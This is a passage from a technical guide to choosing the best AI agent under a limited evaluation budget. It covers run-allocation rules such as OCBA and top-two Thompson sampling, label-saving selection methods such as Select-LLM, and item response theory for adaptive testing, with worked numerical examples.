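Within each round, the elimination rules give every surviving agent the same number of runs, even one far behind the others. A second family of rules sets each agent's share of the budget by how hard it is to tell that agent from the leader. Suppose four agents solve 70%, 66%, 55% and 40% of all queries, and each runs on its own random queries. The last two are easy to rule out, so nearly all the runs should go to the first two.

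### How many runs each agent should get

Engineers met this problem when they used slow, noisy simulations to choose among designs for factories and networks. Chen, Lin, Yücesan and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*, introduced the standard answer, optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA). Number the agents from best to worst, and let σᵢ² be the variance of a single result from agent i, which is p(1 − p) for an agent with success rate p. Every agent except the leader gets the weight

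wᵢ = σᵢ² / Δᵢ²

and the leader gets

w₁ = σ₁ × √(w₂²/σ₂² + w₃²/σ₃² + … + wₘ²/σₘ²)

An agent's share of the budget is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

| Success rate | Variance of one result | Gap | Weight | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | none | 136.1 | 47% |
| 66% | 0.224 | 0.04 | 140.3 | 48% |
| 55% | 0.248 | 0.15 | 11.0 | 4% |
| 40% | 0.240 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 1% |

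The weight for a trailing agent has the same form as the sample-size formula for telling two agents apart, the variance divided by the squared gap. The leader has a separate rule because every comparison includes it. If k rivals are equally far behind and all the variances are equal, the leader gets √k times as many runs as each rival. With nine such rivals, the leader gets three times as many runs as each of them, which is a quarter of the budget.

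Glynn and Juneja (2004), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization*, put this kind of allocation on a rigorous footing and extended it to scores that aren't normally distributed. They used large-deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks as the sample grows. If agent i always gets a fixed share sᵢ of T runs and scores are normal, the chance that it finishes ahead of the leader shrinks roughly like exp(−T × rateᵢ), where

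rateᵢ = Δᵢ² / (2 × (σ₁²/s₁ + σᵢ²/sᵢ))

With a large budget, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the rival with the lowest rate. The best shares therefore make all the rates equal, since otherwise the evaluator could reduce the risk by moving runs to that rival from one with a higher rate. OCBA only approximates these shares. In the example, the exact solution for normal scores gives the last two agents even less than OCBA does, about 2% and 0.5%.

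In this example, equal allocation needs about 1.9 times as many runs as the OCBA shares to reach the same error probability at large budgets. OCBA's advantage is smaller when runs are scarce. With 2,000 runs, a normal approximation gives an error probability of about 4% for the OCBA shares and 9% for equal allocation. With 1,000 runs, the figures are roughly 15% and 17%, because the OCBA shares give the two weak agents only 38 and 9 runs, and one of them can come out ahead by luck.

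### When the early estimates are wrong

The formula requires the gaps, which the evaluation is meant to estimate. In practice, the evaluator runs every agent a few times, puts the estimated means and variances into the formula, and calculates how many runs each agent should have had by now. Only agents below their target get more runs. The evaluator then raises the budget by a small step, recalculates, and continues until the total budget is used up.

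Moderate errors tend to correct themselves. Suppose that after ten runs each, the four agents have solved 5, 8, 6 and 4 queries. The first agent is the best of the four, and it does this badly about 15% of the time. The formula then treats the 66% agent as the leader and gives the best agent 18% of the runs instead of 47%, which is still enough for its average to recover.

When runs are scored only as success or failure, an agent whose initial runs all succeed or all fail may never run again, because its estimated variance is zero and so is its share of the remaining runs. An agent that solves 66% of queries gets its first five right 12.5% of the time. Its average then stays at 100% while the other agents' averages settle at their true values, so the evaluator picks the wrong agent however large the budget is, unless another agent also had a perfect start. With ten initial runs, the chance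 of a perfect start falls to 1.6%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record before estimating the variance keeps the estimate above zero, so every agent continues to run.

In *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, Wu and Zhou (2018) found a milder form of the same problem with normally distributed scores. If the initial sample has a fixed size N₀, an unlucky start can leave the best agent with few further runs, and OCBA's error probability falls no faster than a constant divided by T to the power (m − 1)(N₀ − 1). Equal allocation's error probability falls exponentially, so it must eventually drop below OCBA's as T grows. For four agents and ten initial runs, though, the power is 27, and the error may be negligible long before that happens.

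The proposed remedy is to make the initial sample grow with the budget. In six simulated problems with five or ten designs, versions that spent a fifth of the budget on the initial sample chose correctly more often than ordinary OCBA with ten initial runs per design, at every budget tested. On two problems, ordinary OCBA needed about three times as many runs as one of the new versions to be right 95% of the time. In both, the best design had a standard deviation four or five times that of the others. Agents with success rates between 40% and 70% can't have standard deviations that far apart. The improvement was less visible when the variances were equal.

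Still, the larger initial sample is a safeguard that uses little of the budget. In the four-agent example with 2,000 runs, each agent starts with 100 runs. Together, the two weak agents get 106 more runs than the formula would give them, or about 5% of the budget.

### Testing the leader against one challenger

Some rules choose which two agents to compare next without calculating shares. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues introduced one called LUCB, short for "lower and upper confidence bounds", in 2012. At each step, it runs the agent with the highest average once and, from the rest, the agent with the highest upper confidence bound once. An agent's upper confidence bound is its average plus a margin that shrinks as its runs accumulate.

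Suppose the margin is 15 points after 50 runs and 34 points after 10. If the 66% agent has had 50 runs and the 55% agent 10, and both averages are accurate, their upper bounds are 81% and 89%. The 55% agent is the next challenger because it has had too few runs to be ruled out. More runs shrink its margin, and once its upper bound falls below 81%, the 66% agent becomes the challenger.

LUCB is a fixed-confidence rule, so it stops when the leader's lower bound is above every other agent's upper bound, or close enough to satisfy the evaluator. An evaluator with a fixed budget can follow the same steps and stop when the budget runs out, but then has to choose the width of the margin, much as with UCB-E's parameter. LUCB also makes it easy to test agents on the same queries. If all the agents work through one shuffled list, the leader has usually answered the most queries, so the challenger's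 next query is often one the leader has already answered.

Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, proposed top-two sampling, which chooses the pair by probability. The evaluator starts with a prior, for example that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates it after each run. An agent with s successes and f failures then has a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. In the version called top-two Thompson sampling, each step goes as follows:

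1. Draw one plausible success rate for each agent from its distribution. Call the agent with the highest draw the leader.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, run the leader.
3. On tails, repeat the draws until a different agent comes out highest, and run that agent.

An agent with five successes in five runs still has a wide distribution under this rule, so it keeps getting runs, and a lucky start can't keep it in first place permanently. As evidence accumulates, the best agent gets half of the runs, and the others share the rest according to how hard they are to rule out. The rule does this without calculating the gaps between agents.

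Without the coin, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling, which runs whichever agent has the highest draw. Once the leader has a 95% probability of being the best, the rule tests another agent only about once in 20 runs, so resolving the remaining doubt takes many runs. Russo compared the rules on five arms with success rates from 10% to 50%. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more runs than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. The top-two rules needed fewer than half as many runs as equal allocation to reach the same confidence.

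Russo proves that the probability assigned to the wrong agents shrinks exponentially, and that with a fair coin the rate is at least half of the best possible. Adjusting the coin's bias to suit the agents being compared can achieve the best rate. This guarantee covers the evaluator's calculated confidence as runs accumulate, but doesn't bound the chance of a wrong choice after a fixed number of runs.

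Zouhar and colleagues describe a cruder rule that uses only the current ranking. The agent in place r runs next with probability proportional to 1/r, so four agents get 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the runs. The runner-up gets half as many runs as under OCBA, and the last agent gets about thirteen times as many. This rule could be reasonable early on, when the order of the agents is easier to estimate than the gaps between them. Zouhar and colleagues also propose a rule that uses the gaps. It runs the agent whose next result should most increase confidence in the ranking, giving the most weight to mistakes near the top.

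### What an evaluator loses by not knowing the gaps

Researchers measure that loss by comparing real rules with the static oracle, an imaginary evaluator who knows every agent's true success rate and sets the best fixed shares before the first run. Even with this knowledge, the oracle must pick the agent with the highest average. Its rate is the lowest rateᵢ in the formula above, with the shares chosen to make that minimum as high as possible.

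Adaptive rules such as OCBA end up giving each agent nearly the same share of runs as the oracle does. But Wu and Zhou's result shows that the final shares are a poor guide to the risk of a bad start, so a rule can match the oracle's shares in the long run and still have a much higher error probability.

*Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* gives the loss of order log m mentioned in the previous section. For any rule, there is a set of agents on which the error probability is at least

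(1/6) × exp(−400 × T / (H × log m))

where H is H1 without the term for the best agent. The proof starts from a baseline in which the best agent solves 50% of queries and every other agent i solves dᵢ less. It then creates an altered field for each of these agents, in which agent i solves dᵢ more than 50% and is therefore the best.

Only runs of agent i can distinguish its altered field from the baseline. If these runs happen to look like baseline results, the evaluator divides the budget as in the baseline and picks the wrong agent. The chance of this mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of runs that agent i gets in the baseline. To keep the chance as small as the difficulty of altered field i allows, the evaluator must give agent i a certain fraction of the budget. When the distances dᵢ increase in equal steps, these fractions are roughly proportional to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on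 up to 1/m, which add up to about log m. With enough agents, the fractions add up to more than the whole budget, so at least one agent gets too few runs.

The constants make this bound useless for planning, since with 50 agents the theorem applies only above about 19 million runs. The logarithm in the proof comes from using fields of very different difficulty. When the altered fields are all about equally hard, the proof does not establish a logarithmic loss, and the paper leaves open whether a rule could avoid it.

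### Qin's open problem and Goldberger's answer

In the fixed-confidence version, every set of agents has a minimum expected number of runs. As the allowed chance of error shrinks, the ratio of the runs an algorithm called Track-and-Stop is expected to use to that minimum approaches 1 for every set. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the fixed-budget version has a similar "complexity", meaning a rate for each set of agents that no rule can beat and that a single rule achieves for every set. The two obvious candidates, the fixed-confidence formula and the static oracle's rate, had already failed for large numbers of agents with success-or-failure outcomes. Qin also asked whether any rule other than equal allocation always does at least as well as equal allocation.

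Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proves that no such complexity exists for three or more arms. For every rule whose error probability goes to zero as the budget grows, there is a set of agents on which its rate is at most

1 / (1 + log(m)/8)

times the static oracle's. This covers success-or-failure scores and other common distributions. The best earlier result for normal scores needed at least e^(80/3) arms, or about 380 billion.

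The proof also uses a baseline and a set of altered fields, but it spaces the agents so that each is vastly further behind than the one before. In one altered field, the second agent narrowly overtakes the first and the others stay far behind. The oracle would spend almost the whole budget on the first two, and a rule can match it only by doing the same. In another altered field, the third agent becomes the best. To match the oracle there, a rule must spend about 17% of the budget on the third agent even when its results look very poor, in case those results are bad luck.

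No evaluator can spend 100% of the budget on two agents and 17% on a third. With five agents, the fourth requires another 13% and the fifth another 11%, so the total is 142%. In general, agent j, from the third on, requires 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² of the budget. Adding these shares gives a stronger limit than the formula with the logarithm. For any rule, there is some field of five agents on which it achieves at most 71% of the oracle's rate, and some field of 50 on which it achieves at most 34%.

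This rules out a complexity because the oracle's shares for any given field are a permitted rule, even though they would be a bad choice on most other fields. The complexity would therefore have to be at least the oracle's rate on every field, and no single rule can reach that rate on all of them.

One part of Qin's first question remains open. Qin suspected that the class of all rules whose error goes to zero was too broad, and suggested allowing only those that are never worse than equal allocation. Goldberger's argument doesn't rule out a complexity within this narrower class, because the oracle's shares for one field can be worse than equal allocation on another and so would not be allowed.

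The sets of agents in the proof are very unlike an ordinary shortlist. They are so widely spaced that Goldberger shrinks all the gaps to fit the success rates between 0 and 1. With five agents and a spacing factor of ten, the top two in the baseline differ by one in a million. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee the oracle's rate everywhere, but it doesn't imply a threefold loss for a typical set of 50 coding agents. In the other direction, *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that fixing the budget instead of the confidence makes the problem harder by at most logarithmic factors.

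### A rule that is never worse than equal allocation

Qin's second question has a more encouraging answer, at least for normally distributed scores with equal variances. With three or more arms, Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, prove that a simple two-stage design has a better rate than equal allocation on every possible set of arms. The evaluator runs all m agents equally, drops the weakest s of them, divides the remaining runs equally among the rest, and picks the one with the highest average over both stages. The first stage must use more than

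1/2 + 1/(2(m − s))

of the budget. With four agents and one to be dropped, that is just over two thirds.

The long first stage makes the guarantee possible. Successive rejects makes its first cut earlier, and at large budgets it does worse than equal allocation when all the rivals are equally good. Imbens and colleagues also simulated a charity experiment with three matching-gift offers and a control group. In it, 98% of the people approached gave nothing, so the scores were far from normally distributed. The two designs did about equally well with small samples, but the two-stage design improved faster as the sample grew.

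The guarantee needs at least three agents. With two, the evaluator can't drop either one. For success-or-failure scores, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere proved in 2024 that no rule can do at least as well as equal allocation on every pair of agents and better on some.

### Choosing among five agents or fifty

For equal variances and large budgets, the formulas above show how much the number of agents matters:

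| | 5 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs needed by equal allocation, as a multiple of the oracle's, with one close rival and the rest far behind | 2.5 | 25 |
| The same, with all rivals equally close | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Runs needed by any rule on its least favourable field, as a multiple of the oracle's | at least 1.4 | at least 2.9 |

With five agents, even perfect knowledge of the gaps would save at most 60% of the runs, and only 10% if the rivals were equally close. The choice among OCBA, top-two sampling and elimination therefore matters little. An evaluator could reasonably give every agent a decent initial sample, then use most of the remaining runs on the top two or three. Judging by Kotawala's comparisons, running these agents on the same queries may well save more than fine-tuning how the runs are divided among them.

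With 50 agents, adapting can save far more, but early mistakes are also more likely because each agent gets so few runs at first. Top-two sampling with a fair coin does poorly if all 49 rivals are equally close. It gives the leader half of the runs, compared with 12.5% under the oracle, so its rate is no better than that of equal allocation.

A two-stage design suits a field of this size. With 5,000 runs, the evaluator could give each of the 50 agents 56 runs, which uses slightly more than the 55% of the budget required for the guarantee, and keep the top ten. Dividing the other 2,200 runs equally would bring each remaining agent to 276, compared with 100 under equal allocation. Using OCBA or top-two sampling in the second stage would give up the formal guarantee but send more runs to the closest contenders, and the evaluator would already have 56 results per agent for estimating the gaps.

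## Choosing queries on which the leading agents disagree

The allocation rules in the last two sections choose which agent runs next and draw the queries at random. For the two agents at 62% and 58%, only about 48 of the 480 shared queries are discordant. Two agents that give the same answer get the same score, so if both have already run and grading is the expensive part, an evaluator can look for those 48 among the queries where their answers differ before grading any.

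With yes-or-no questions, this search finds exactly the discordant queries, because when two agents answer differently, one must be right and the other wrong. The evaluator needs 48 labels (here, correct answers supplied by an expert) instead of 480 and still knows which agent is ahead across all 480 queries, but the number of runs stays at 960.

### Earlier uses of disagreement

The idea comes from research on training models with few labels. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) illustrates it with a game in which a player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above or below a chosen point. Random points become less useful as the game goes on, because most fall outside the interval where the number could still be. Asking about the midpoint of that interval always halves it, which gives one bit of information.

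For a complicated learning program, nobody can calculate the equivalent of the midpoint. Seung and colleagues instead train a "committee" of programs on the same data and ask for the label of an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. With a simple neural network, the first labels chosen this way helped hardly more than labels of random inputs, but the error eventually fell exponentially with the number of labels, much faster than with random inputs.

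Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012), in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, use disagreement to choose between two finished models. They derive the sampling probabilities that give a statistical test the best chance of telling the models apart. Each query's probability is proportional to

√(average of (d − Δ)²)

where d is the difference between the two models' errors on that query, Δ is their overall gap, and the average covers the labels the query might have. On a yes-or-no question, d is 0 if the models agree, so the weight is just the size of the gap. If they disagree, d is +1 or −1 and the weight is close to 1. With a gap of four points, a query on which they disagree is therefore about 25 times as likely to come up as one on which they agree. If the models disagree on 10% of the pool, about 74% of the labels go to that tenth.

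In tests on spam filtering and two numerical prediction tasks, this method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to choose between two models equally well. Sampling only the inputs on which the models disagreed did almost as well as using the full formula. With more than two models, Sawade and colleagues average the sampling probabilities over all pairs. Averaging still reduced the number of labels needed by about 70% with 13 object-recognition models, but it gives a pair of weak models as much weight as the two leaders.

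### Expected information gain about the best agent

An evaluator can avoid wasting labels on weak candidates by tracking the probability that each candidate is the best. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) does this for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Its method, Model Selector, starts with equal probabilities. After each label, it multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − ε if the candidate was right and by ε if it was wrong, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With ε = 0.1, the ratio of one candidate's probability to another's grows ninefold when the first is right and the second is wrong.

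Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty. It is the sum of −P × log₂ P over all candidates, and it is zero when one candidate is certain to be the best. The expected information gain of a query is the amount by which its label should reduce the entropy on average:

gain = entropy now − Σ (probability of label c) × (entropy after label c)

Model Selector labels the query with the highest gain, updates the probabilities and repeats. When the labels run out, it picks the candidate with the highest accuracy on the labelled queries.

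Okanovic and colleagues tested the method on 18 collections with more than 1,500 classifiers in total. It needed up to 94.15% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best classifier every time. They chose ε without any expert labels, by simulating the selection using the classifiers' own predictions as labels. The best ε is often higher than the leading classifier's real error rate. If that classifier is right 90% of the time, setting ε to its error rate of 0.1 makes the probabilities move too far after a few lucky answers.

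On the Drift dataset, where the test data differ greatly from the training data, the simulation set ε to 0.5. At that value, right and wrong answers count the same, so Model Selector behaves like random sampling. On this dataset, it needed 8% to 24% more labels than the best competing method to find a near-best classifier.

Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, criticize Model Selector for starting with no information about the candidates and treating each query separately. Their method, CODA, uses the classifiers' combined predictions as provisional labels to estimate how often each classifier confuses one category with another. It then updates these estimates with real labels and chooses queries by expected information gain. On 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a classifier within one point of the best,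 and it beat earlier methods on 18 of the tasks. Starting from the consensus risks giving a low initial rating to a candidate that is right where most others are wrong.

### Select-LLM

Model Selector and CODA average over every label a query could have, which is impossible when the answer is a summary or a legal memo. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, which instead compares the candidates' outputs with each other. It needs one output from every candidate on every query and a function s that measures how similar two texts are, for example by checking for an exact match, counting shared words or comparing meanings. In Select-LLM, a label is a reference answer from an expert, and s also scores each output against it.

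The method assumes that if agent j is the best, a reference answer r has a probability proportional to exp(s(r, output of j)/τ). The temperature τ is a parameter that controls how strongly a good match counts as evidence. Let Pⱼ be the current probability that agent j is the best, p(r | j) the probability of reference r if it is, and p(r) the average of p(r | j) weighted by the Pⱼ. The expected information gain is then

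gain = Σⱼ Σᵣ Pⱼ × p(r | j) × log(p(r | j) / p(r))

This is the same quantity as the drop in entropy, written in another form. The sum over r covers every text that the expert could write, so nobody can compute it directly. Durmazkeser and colleagues remove r in three steps:

1. They write x for the ratio p(r | j)/p(r) and replace x log x with (x − 1) + (x − 1)²/2, which is accurate when x is near 1. The first term averages to zero. The second becomes an average of squared differences between pairs of agents.
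2. They treat the exponential as a straight line, so the difference between two agents' probabilities becomes proportional to the difference between their similarity scores.
3. They replace the average squared difference between s(r, output j) and s(r, output k), taken over all possible references, with a constant times 1 − s(output j, output k).

The result is a simple rule, which is to label the query with the lowest value of

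score = Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ × Pₖ × s(output j, output k)

With exact-match similarity, this score is the probability that two agents gave the same answer, if each is drawn at random according to its probability of being the best. Disagreement between two likely winners therefore lowers the score much more than disagreement between two unlikely ones.

The third approximation is the most questionable. With exact matches, the squared difference between two agents' scores is 1 only if their answers differ and one matches the reference. Its average is the probability that exactly one agent is right, which is low on a very hard query. Select-LLM uses the same constant for every query, so it can't distinguish a query that one agent solves from a query that both fail in different ways. It can give the best possible score to a query that every agent fails, even though labelling that query leaves the probabilities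 unchanged.

Durmazkeser and colleagues checked the rule in an artificial setting with only 256 possible responses, where they could calculate the exact gain. The rule picked the most informative of 100 queries at least 83.6% of the time and one of the top five at least 99.9% of the time. But the outputs were random and the references followed the method's assumptions, so no query was systematically harder than the others. The check is therefore weak evidence of how the rule handles hard queries that all agents fail.

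After each label, Select-LLM multiplies Pⱼ by exp(s(r, output j)/τ) and rescales. At the end, it picks the agent with the highest probability. If the agents start with equal probabilities, this is the agent with the highest total score on the labelled queries. The temperature τ therefore affects the final choice only by influencing which queries get labelled.

These probabilities are not a reliable measure of confidence. The odds between two agents depend only on the difference in their wins, so 8 wins to 1 gives the same odds as 48 to 41. Under McNemar's test, the first result would be significant and the second would not. A 95% probability from Select-LLM for one agent is therefore not enough reason to stop the evaluation.

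To set the temperature without labels, Durmazkeser and colleagues give each output a provisional score, its average similarity to all the candidates' outputs on that query. They simulate the whole selection with these scores at 14 temperatures from 0.1 to 5 and keep the temperature that works best. These scores favor the most typical candidate, which may not be the best one, but they are needed only to find a sensible temperature. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 4, and nearby values usually gave similar results.

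### One step by hand

Suppose agents A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of being the best, and similarity means an exact match. Each agent matches itself, which adds 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42 to the score of every query. If only C gives a different answer, A and B match each other, which adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. If only B gives a different answer, the match between A and C adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

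The table compares these scores with the expected information gain from Model Selector's update at ε = 0.1. The gain depends on what the evaluator assumes about the label. The third column gives the gain when each agent's answer is equally likely to be correct, and the last column gives it when the answers are weighted by the agents' probabilities of being the best.

| Answers | Select-LLM score (lower is better) | Gain, agents weighted equally | Gain, agents weighted by probability |
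|---|---|---|---|
| Only C differs | 0.82 | 0.15 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Only B differs | 0.52 | 0.49 bits | 0.51 bits |
| All three differ | 0.42 | 0.45 bits | 0.67 bits |

Select-LLM chooses the query on which all three agents differ. With equal weights, the exact calculation ranks the query on which only B differs slightly higher, because on the other query the label could favour C, which had looked unlikely to win, and that would increase the uncertainty. Weighting by probability makes that outcome count less, and the exact calculation then ranks the queries in the same order as Select-LLM.

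Suppose the expert's label matches A's answer and the temperature is 0.5. The update multiplies A's probability by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, and leaves the others unchanged. After rescaling, the three probabilities are about 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. At a temperature of 3, the multiplier is only 1.4 and the probabilities become 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. Select-LLM would then go on much longer choosing queries on which A and B disagree.

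### How many labels it saves

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on recorded outputs from 156 language models on 23 datasets, covering question answering, mathematics, summarization, translation and questions about images. None of the datasets involved agents or writing code. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 random pools of 200 to 1,000 queries and ran Select-LLM, random sampling and four other selection rules on each pool. They then counted how many labels each rule needed to find the best model in every pool.

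Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative on all 23 datasets, with reductions ranging from 14.9% on Russian-English translation to 81.8% on a set of news summaries. The strongest alternative was usually Min Agreement, a rule that picks the queries on which the models' outputs are least similar and gives all models equal weight. Select-LLM's advantage over it suggests that concentrating on the models likely to be best is worth the extra calculation. Running all the methods on all the pools took an ordinary laptop less than seven minutes per dataset.

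An evaluator with a small budget will stop long before a method can find the best model in all 1,000 pools. On six datasets, Min Agreement was ahead at first, though never beyond the first 16% of the pool. In a pool of 500 queries, that is up to 80 labels, which may be the evaluator's whole budget. Select-LLM starts with equal probabilities and also begins by looking for general disagreement, so its early success depends on whether the best model happens to do well on those first queries.

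Select-LLM kept its advantage when the goal was only to find a model close to the best. Tolerances of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% below the best score gave 69 comparisons across the datasets. Select-LLM needed fewer labels in 68 of them and 0.45% more in the other.

They also measured how bad an unlucky choice could be, using the loss that only 5% of pools exceeded. They compared the methods at the budgets where Select-LLM found the best model in 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of pools. Select-LLM had the smallest loss, or tied for it, in 64 of 92 comparisons. But 23 of those 64 were at the 100% budgets, where its loss is zero by definition.

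At the 70% budgets, Select-LLM had or shared the smallest loss on only 10 of the 23 datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Select-LLM's loss was 14.4%, compared with 2.0% to 2.6% for the alternatives. An evaluator who has very few labels and mainly wants to avoid a bad choice might do better with random queries, at least until it is clear which candidates are leading.

### The earlier version with a judge

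An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (October 2025), described a different method called LLM Selector. Instead of reference answers, it used a judge model, which was GPT-4 for text and another model for answers about images. For each selected query, the judge compared every candidate's response with that of one fixed baseline model and recorded a win, a draw or a loss. The best candidate was the one with the highest win rate. To choose queries before running the judge, LLM Selector used ten "weak judges", simple programs that compare short runs of words in the responses.

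LLM Selector needed fewer annotations than the strongest alternative on three of six benchmarks, with reductions of 58% on Arena-Hard, 50% on MEDIQA and 40% on MT-Bench. It needed about the same number on the other three. The MT-Bench test was small, with 80 dialogues and six models. On AlpacaEval, LLM Selector needed 7% more annotations than the strongest alternative to get within one point of the best win rate.

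These savings can't be compared directly with Select-LLM's because the datasets and the definition of the best model are different. The 2026 version uses reference answers again because judges can be biased, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Reference answers make its labels more trustworthy but exclude tasks that have no suitable reference, such as open-ended advice. A judge can evaluate those tasks without a reference by comparing two responses directly.

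### Using disagreement to choose between agents

Both methods need an output from every candidate on every query before they select anything. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2004) studies the opposite case, in which the budget limits how often the evaluator can test a model and labels don't count against it. Coding agents with automatic tests fit this case, so Select-LLM would save almost nothing on them.

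Selecting queries can save a lot of money when evaluating the agents that draft legal memos. Ten agents answering 500 queries produce 5,000 memos, which cost $5,000 at a dollar each. If a lawyer charges $300 to assess one memo, grading them all would cost $1.5 million. Labelling 100 selected queries would cost $300,000, because the lawyer still has to read ten memos per query. Select-LLM's experiments avoid this expense by scoring every candidate automatically against one reference answer per query. Without usable references, the lawyer could read only the three leading candidates' memos, which would reduce the bill to $90,000.

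A second difficulty is that different outputs can be equally good. Two correct patches for the same bug may use different variable names or change different files. Take the two agents at 62% and 58% again, which both solve 55% of queries and both fail 35%. The number of their 480 shared queries that look like disagreements depends on the type of output:

| Type of output | Apparent disagreements | Labels saved |
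|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 48 | 90% |
| Short answers, where the agents always fail in different ways | 216 | 55% |
| Code patches, where no two are identical | 480 | none |

All three cases have the same 48 discordant queries. With patches, an exact-match comparison can't find them, and a word-overlap measure may just find the tasks that allow the most varied solutions. Comparing meanings could help. Durmazkeser and colleagues tried this on two sets of news summaries, using BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. At the strictest tolerance, selecting a near-best model took 50% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on one set and 79% fewer on the other. But BERTScore also graded the summaries, so these tests don't show that a human reader would have judged the chosen model best.

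For code, it makes more sense to compare what the patches do. The evaluator could run every patch on the same generated inputs and define similarity as the share of inputs on which two patches give the same result. This doesn't require knowing which result is correct, and it satisfies the mathematical condition that Select-LLM places on its similarity function. For agents that change a customer's booking, the evaluator could compare the final database states and ignore the conversations that led to them. Both comparisons would miss other differences, such as whether code is hard to maintain.

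Select-LLM also treats each recorded output as the agent's fixed answer, so it can use labels on disagreements that would not recur in a second run. Running the leading candidates twice would reveal these disagreements but double the cost of running those candidates.

### Finding disagreements before the runs

One way to reduce the number of runs is to eliminate weak agents first. Suppose the evaluator runs ten agents on 50 random queries, labels all 50, and keeps the top three agents. Those three then run on the other 450 queries, and the evaluator labels only the queries on which they disagree. This takes 500 + 1,350 = 1,850 runs instead of 5,000. The first cut may remove the best agent, as with any elimination rule.

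To save runs in the final as well, the evaluator would have to predict disagreements without the agents' own outputs, perhaps by using smaller models. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) tests the use of a smaller "surrogate" model to guide which queries to label when estimating a single model's score. With a small Qwen model as the surrogate for one about twice its size, 144 labels on the question set MMLU-Redux gave as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. Comparing two agents is a different problem, because both may fail a query on which the surrogate is uncertain.

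Even a rough prediction of which queries are discordant would be useful. Suppose an easily computed signal selects 30% of the pool, and this part contains 70% of the discordant queries. In the example with 10% discordance, about 23% of the selected queries would then be discordant. The evaluator would need about 206 shared queries to find 48 discordant ones, or 412 runs instead of 960. This assumes that the better agent wins the same share of disagreements among the selected queries as among the rest. If the signal disproportionately selects queries that suit one agent, the evaluator would need to correct the comparison for how the queries were chosen.

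Older agents' results on the same queries may help predict where the leading agents will disagree, without requiring new evaluations. A query that every older agent solved probably won't separate two stronger agents, and one that none of them solved may still be too hard for both.

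## Choosing queries by difficulty

Records of which older agents solved which queries make it possible to estimate how hard each query is and how strong each agent is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams, estimates both together. It gives each agent an ability θ and each query a difficulty b on the same scale. A query can also have a discrimination a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In the two-parameter version, the chance that an agent solves a query is

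P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

An agent whose ability θ equals a query's difficulty b succeeds half the time. The simpler Rasch (one-parameter) model uses the same discrimination for every query. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers usually set the average ability to zero.

Suppose two agents have abilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and every query has a discrimination of 2:

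| | Query of difficulty 1.05 | Query of difficulty −1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's chance of success | 57% | 99% |
| Second agent's chance of success | 43% | 98% |
| Chance that exactly one succeeds | 51% | 3% |
| First agent's share of those wins | 65% | 65% |
| Shared queries of this kind needed to separate them | about 170 | about 2,750 |

The last row uses the usual standard of 80% power at the 5% significance level. It assumes the agents' results are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed.

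When queries have equal discrimination, difficulty affects only how often the agents disagree. The stronger agent wins 65% of the disagreements on both kinds of query. It would win only 57% if the discrimination were 1. So the most useful queries have a high discrimination and a difficulty close to the abilities of the agents being compared.

For strong agents, those queries are harder than average. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to agents' results on 250 software-security tasks. The model predicts that the top tier of agents will solve the task of median difficulty 77% of the time. It also predicts that even the strongest agent will succeed less than half the time on each of 66 harder tasks.

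### Testing one agent at its own level

Fisher information measures how much one result should reveal about an agent's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A query's information is largest when P is one half. For an agent with an ability of 1.05, the harder query in the table provides information of 1, and the easier one only 0.064. After several queries, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of their total information.

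Computerized adaptive testing uses this quantity to choose queries one at a time:

1. Start with a guess at the agent's ability, usually the average of past agents.
2. Run the agent on the unused query with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate from the result.
4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

For example, suppose the starting estimate of the agent's ability is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and all queries again have a discrimination of 2. The agent solves a query of difficulty 0, which raises the estimate to 0.52. It then fails a query of difficulty 0.52, and the estimate falls to 0.17 with a standard error of 0.59. The third query would have a difficulty of about 0.17.

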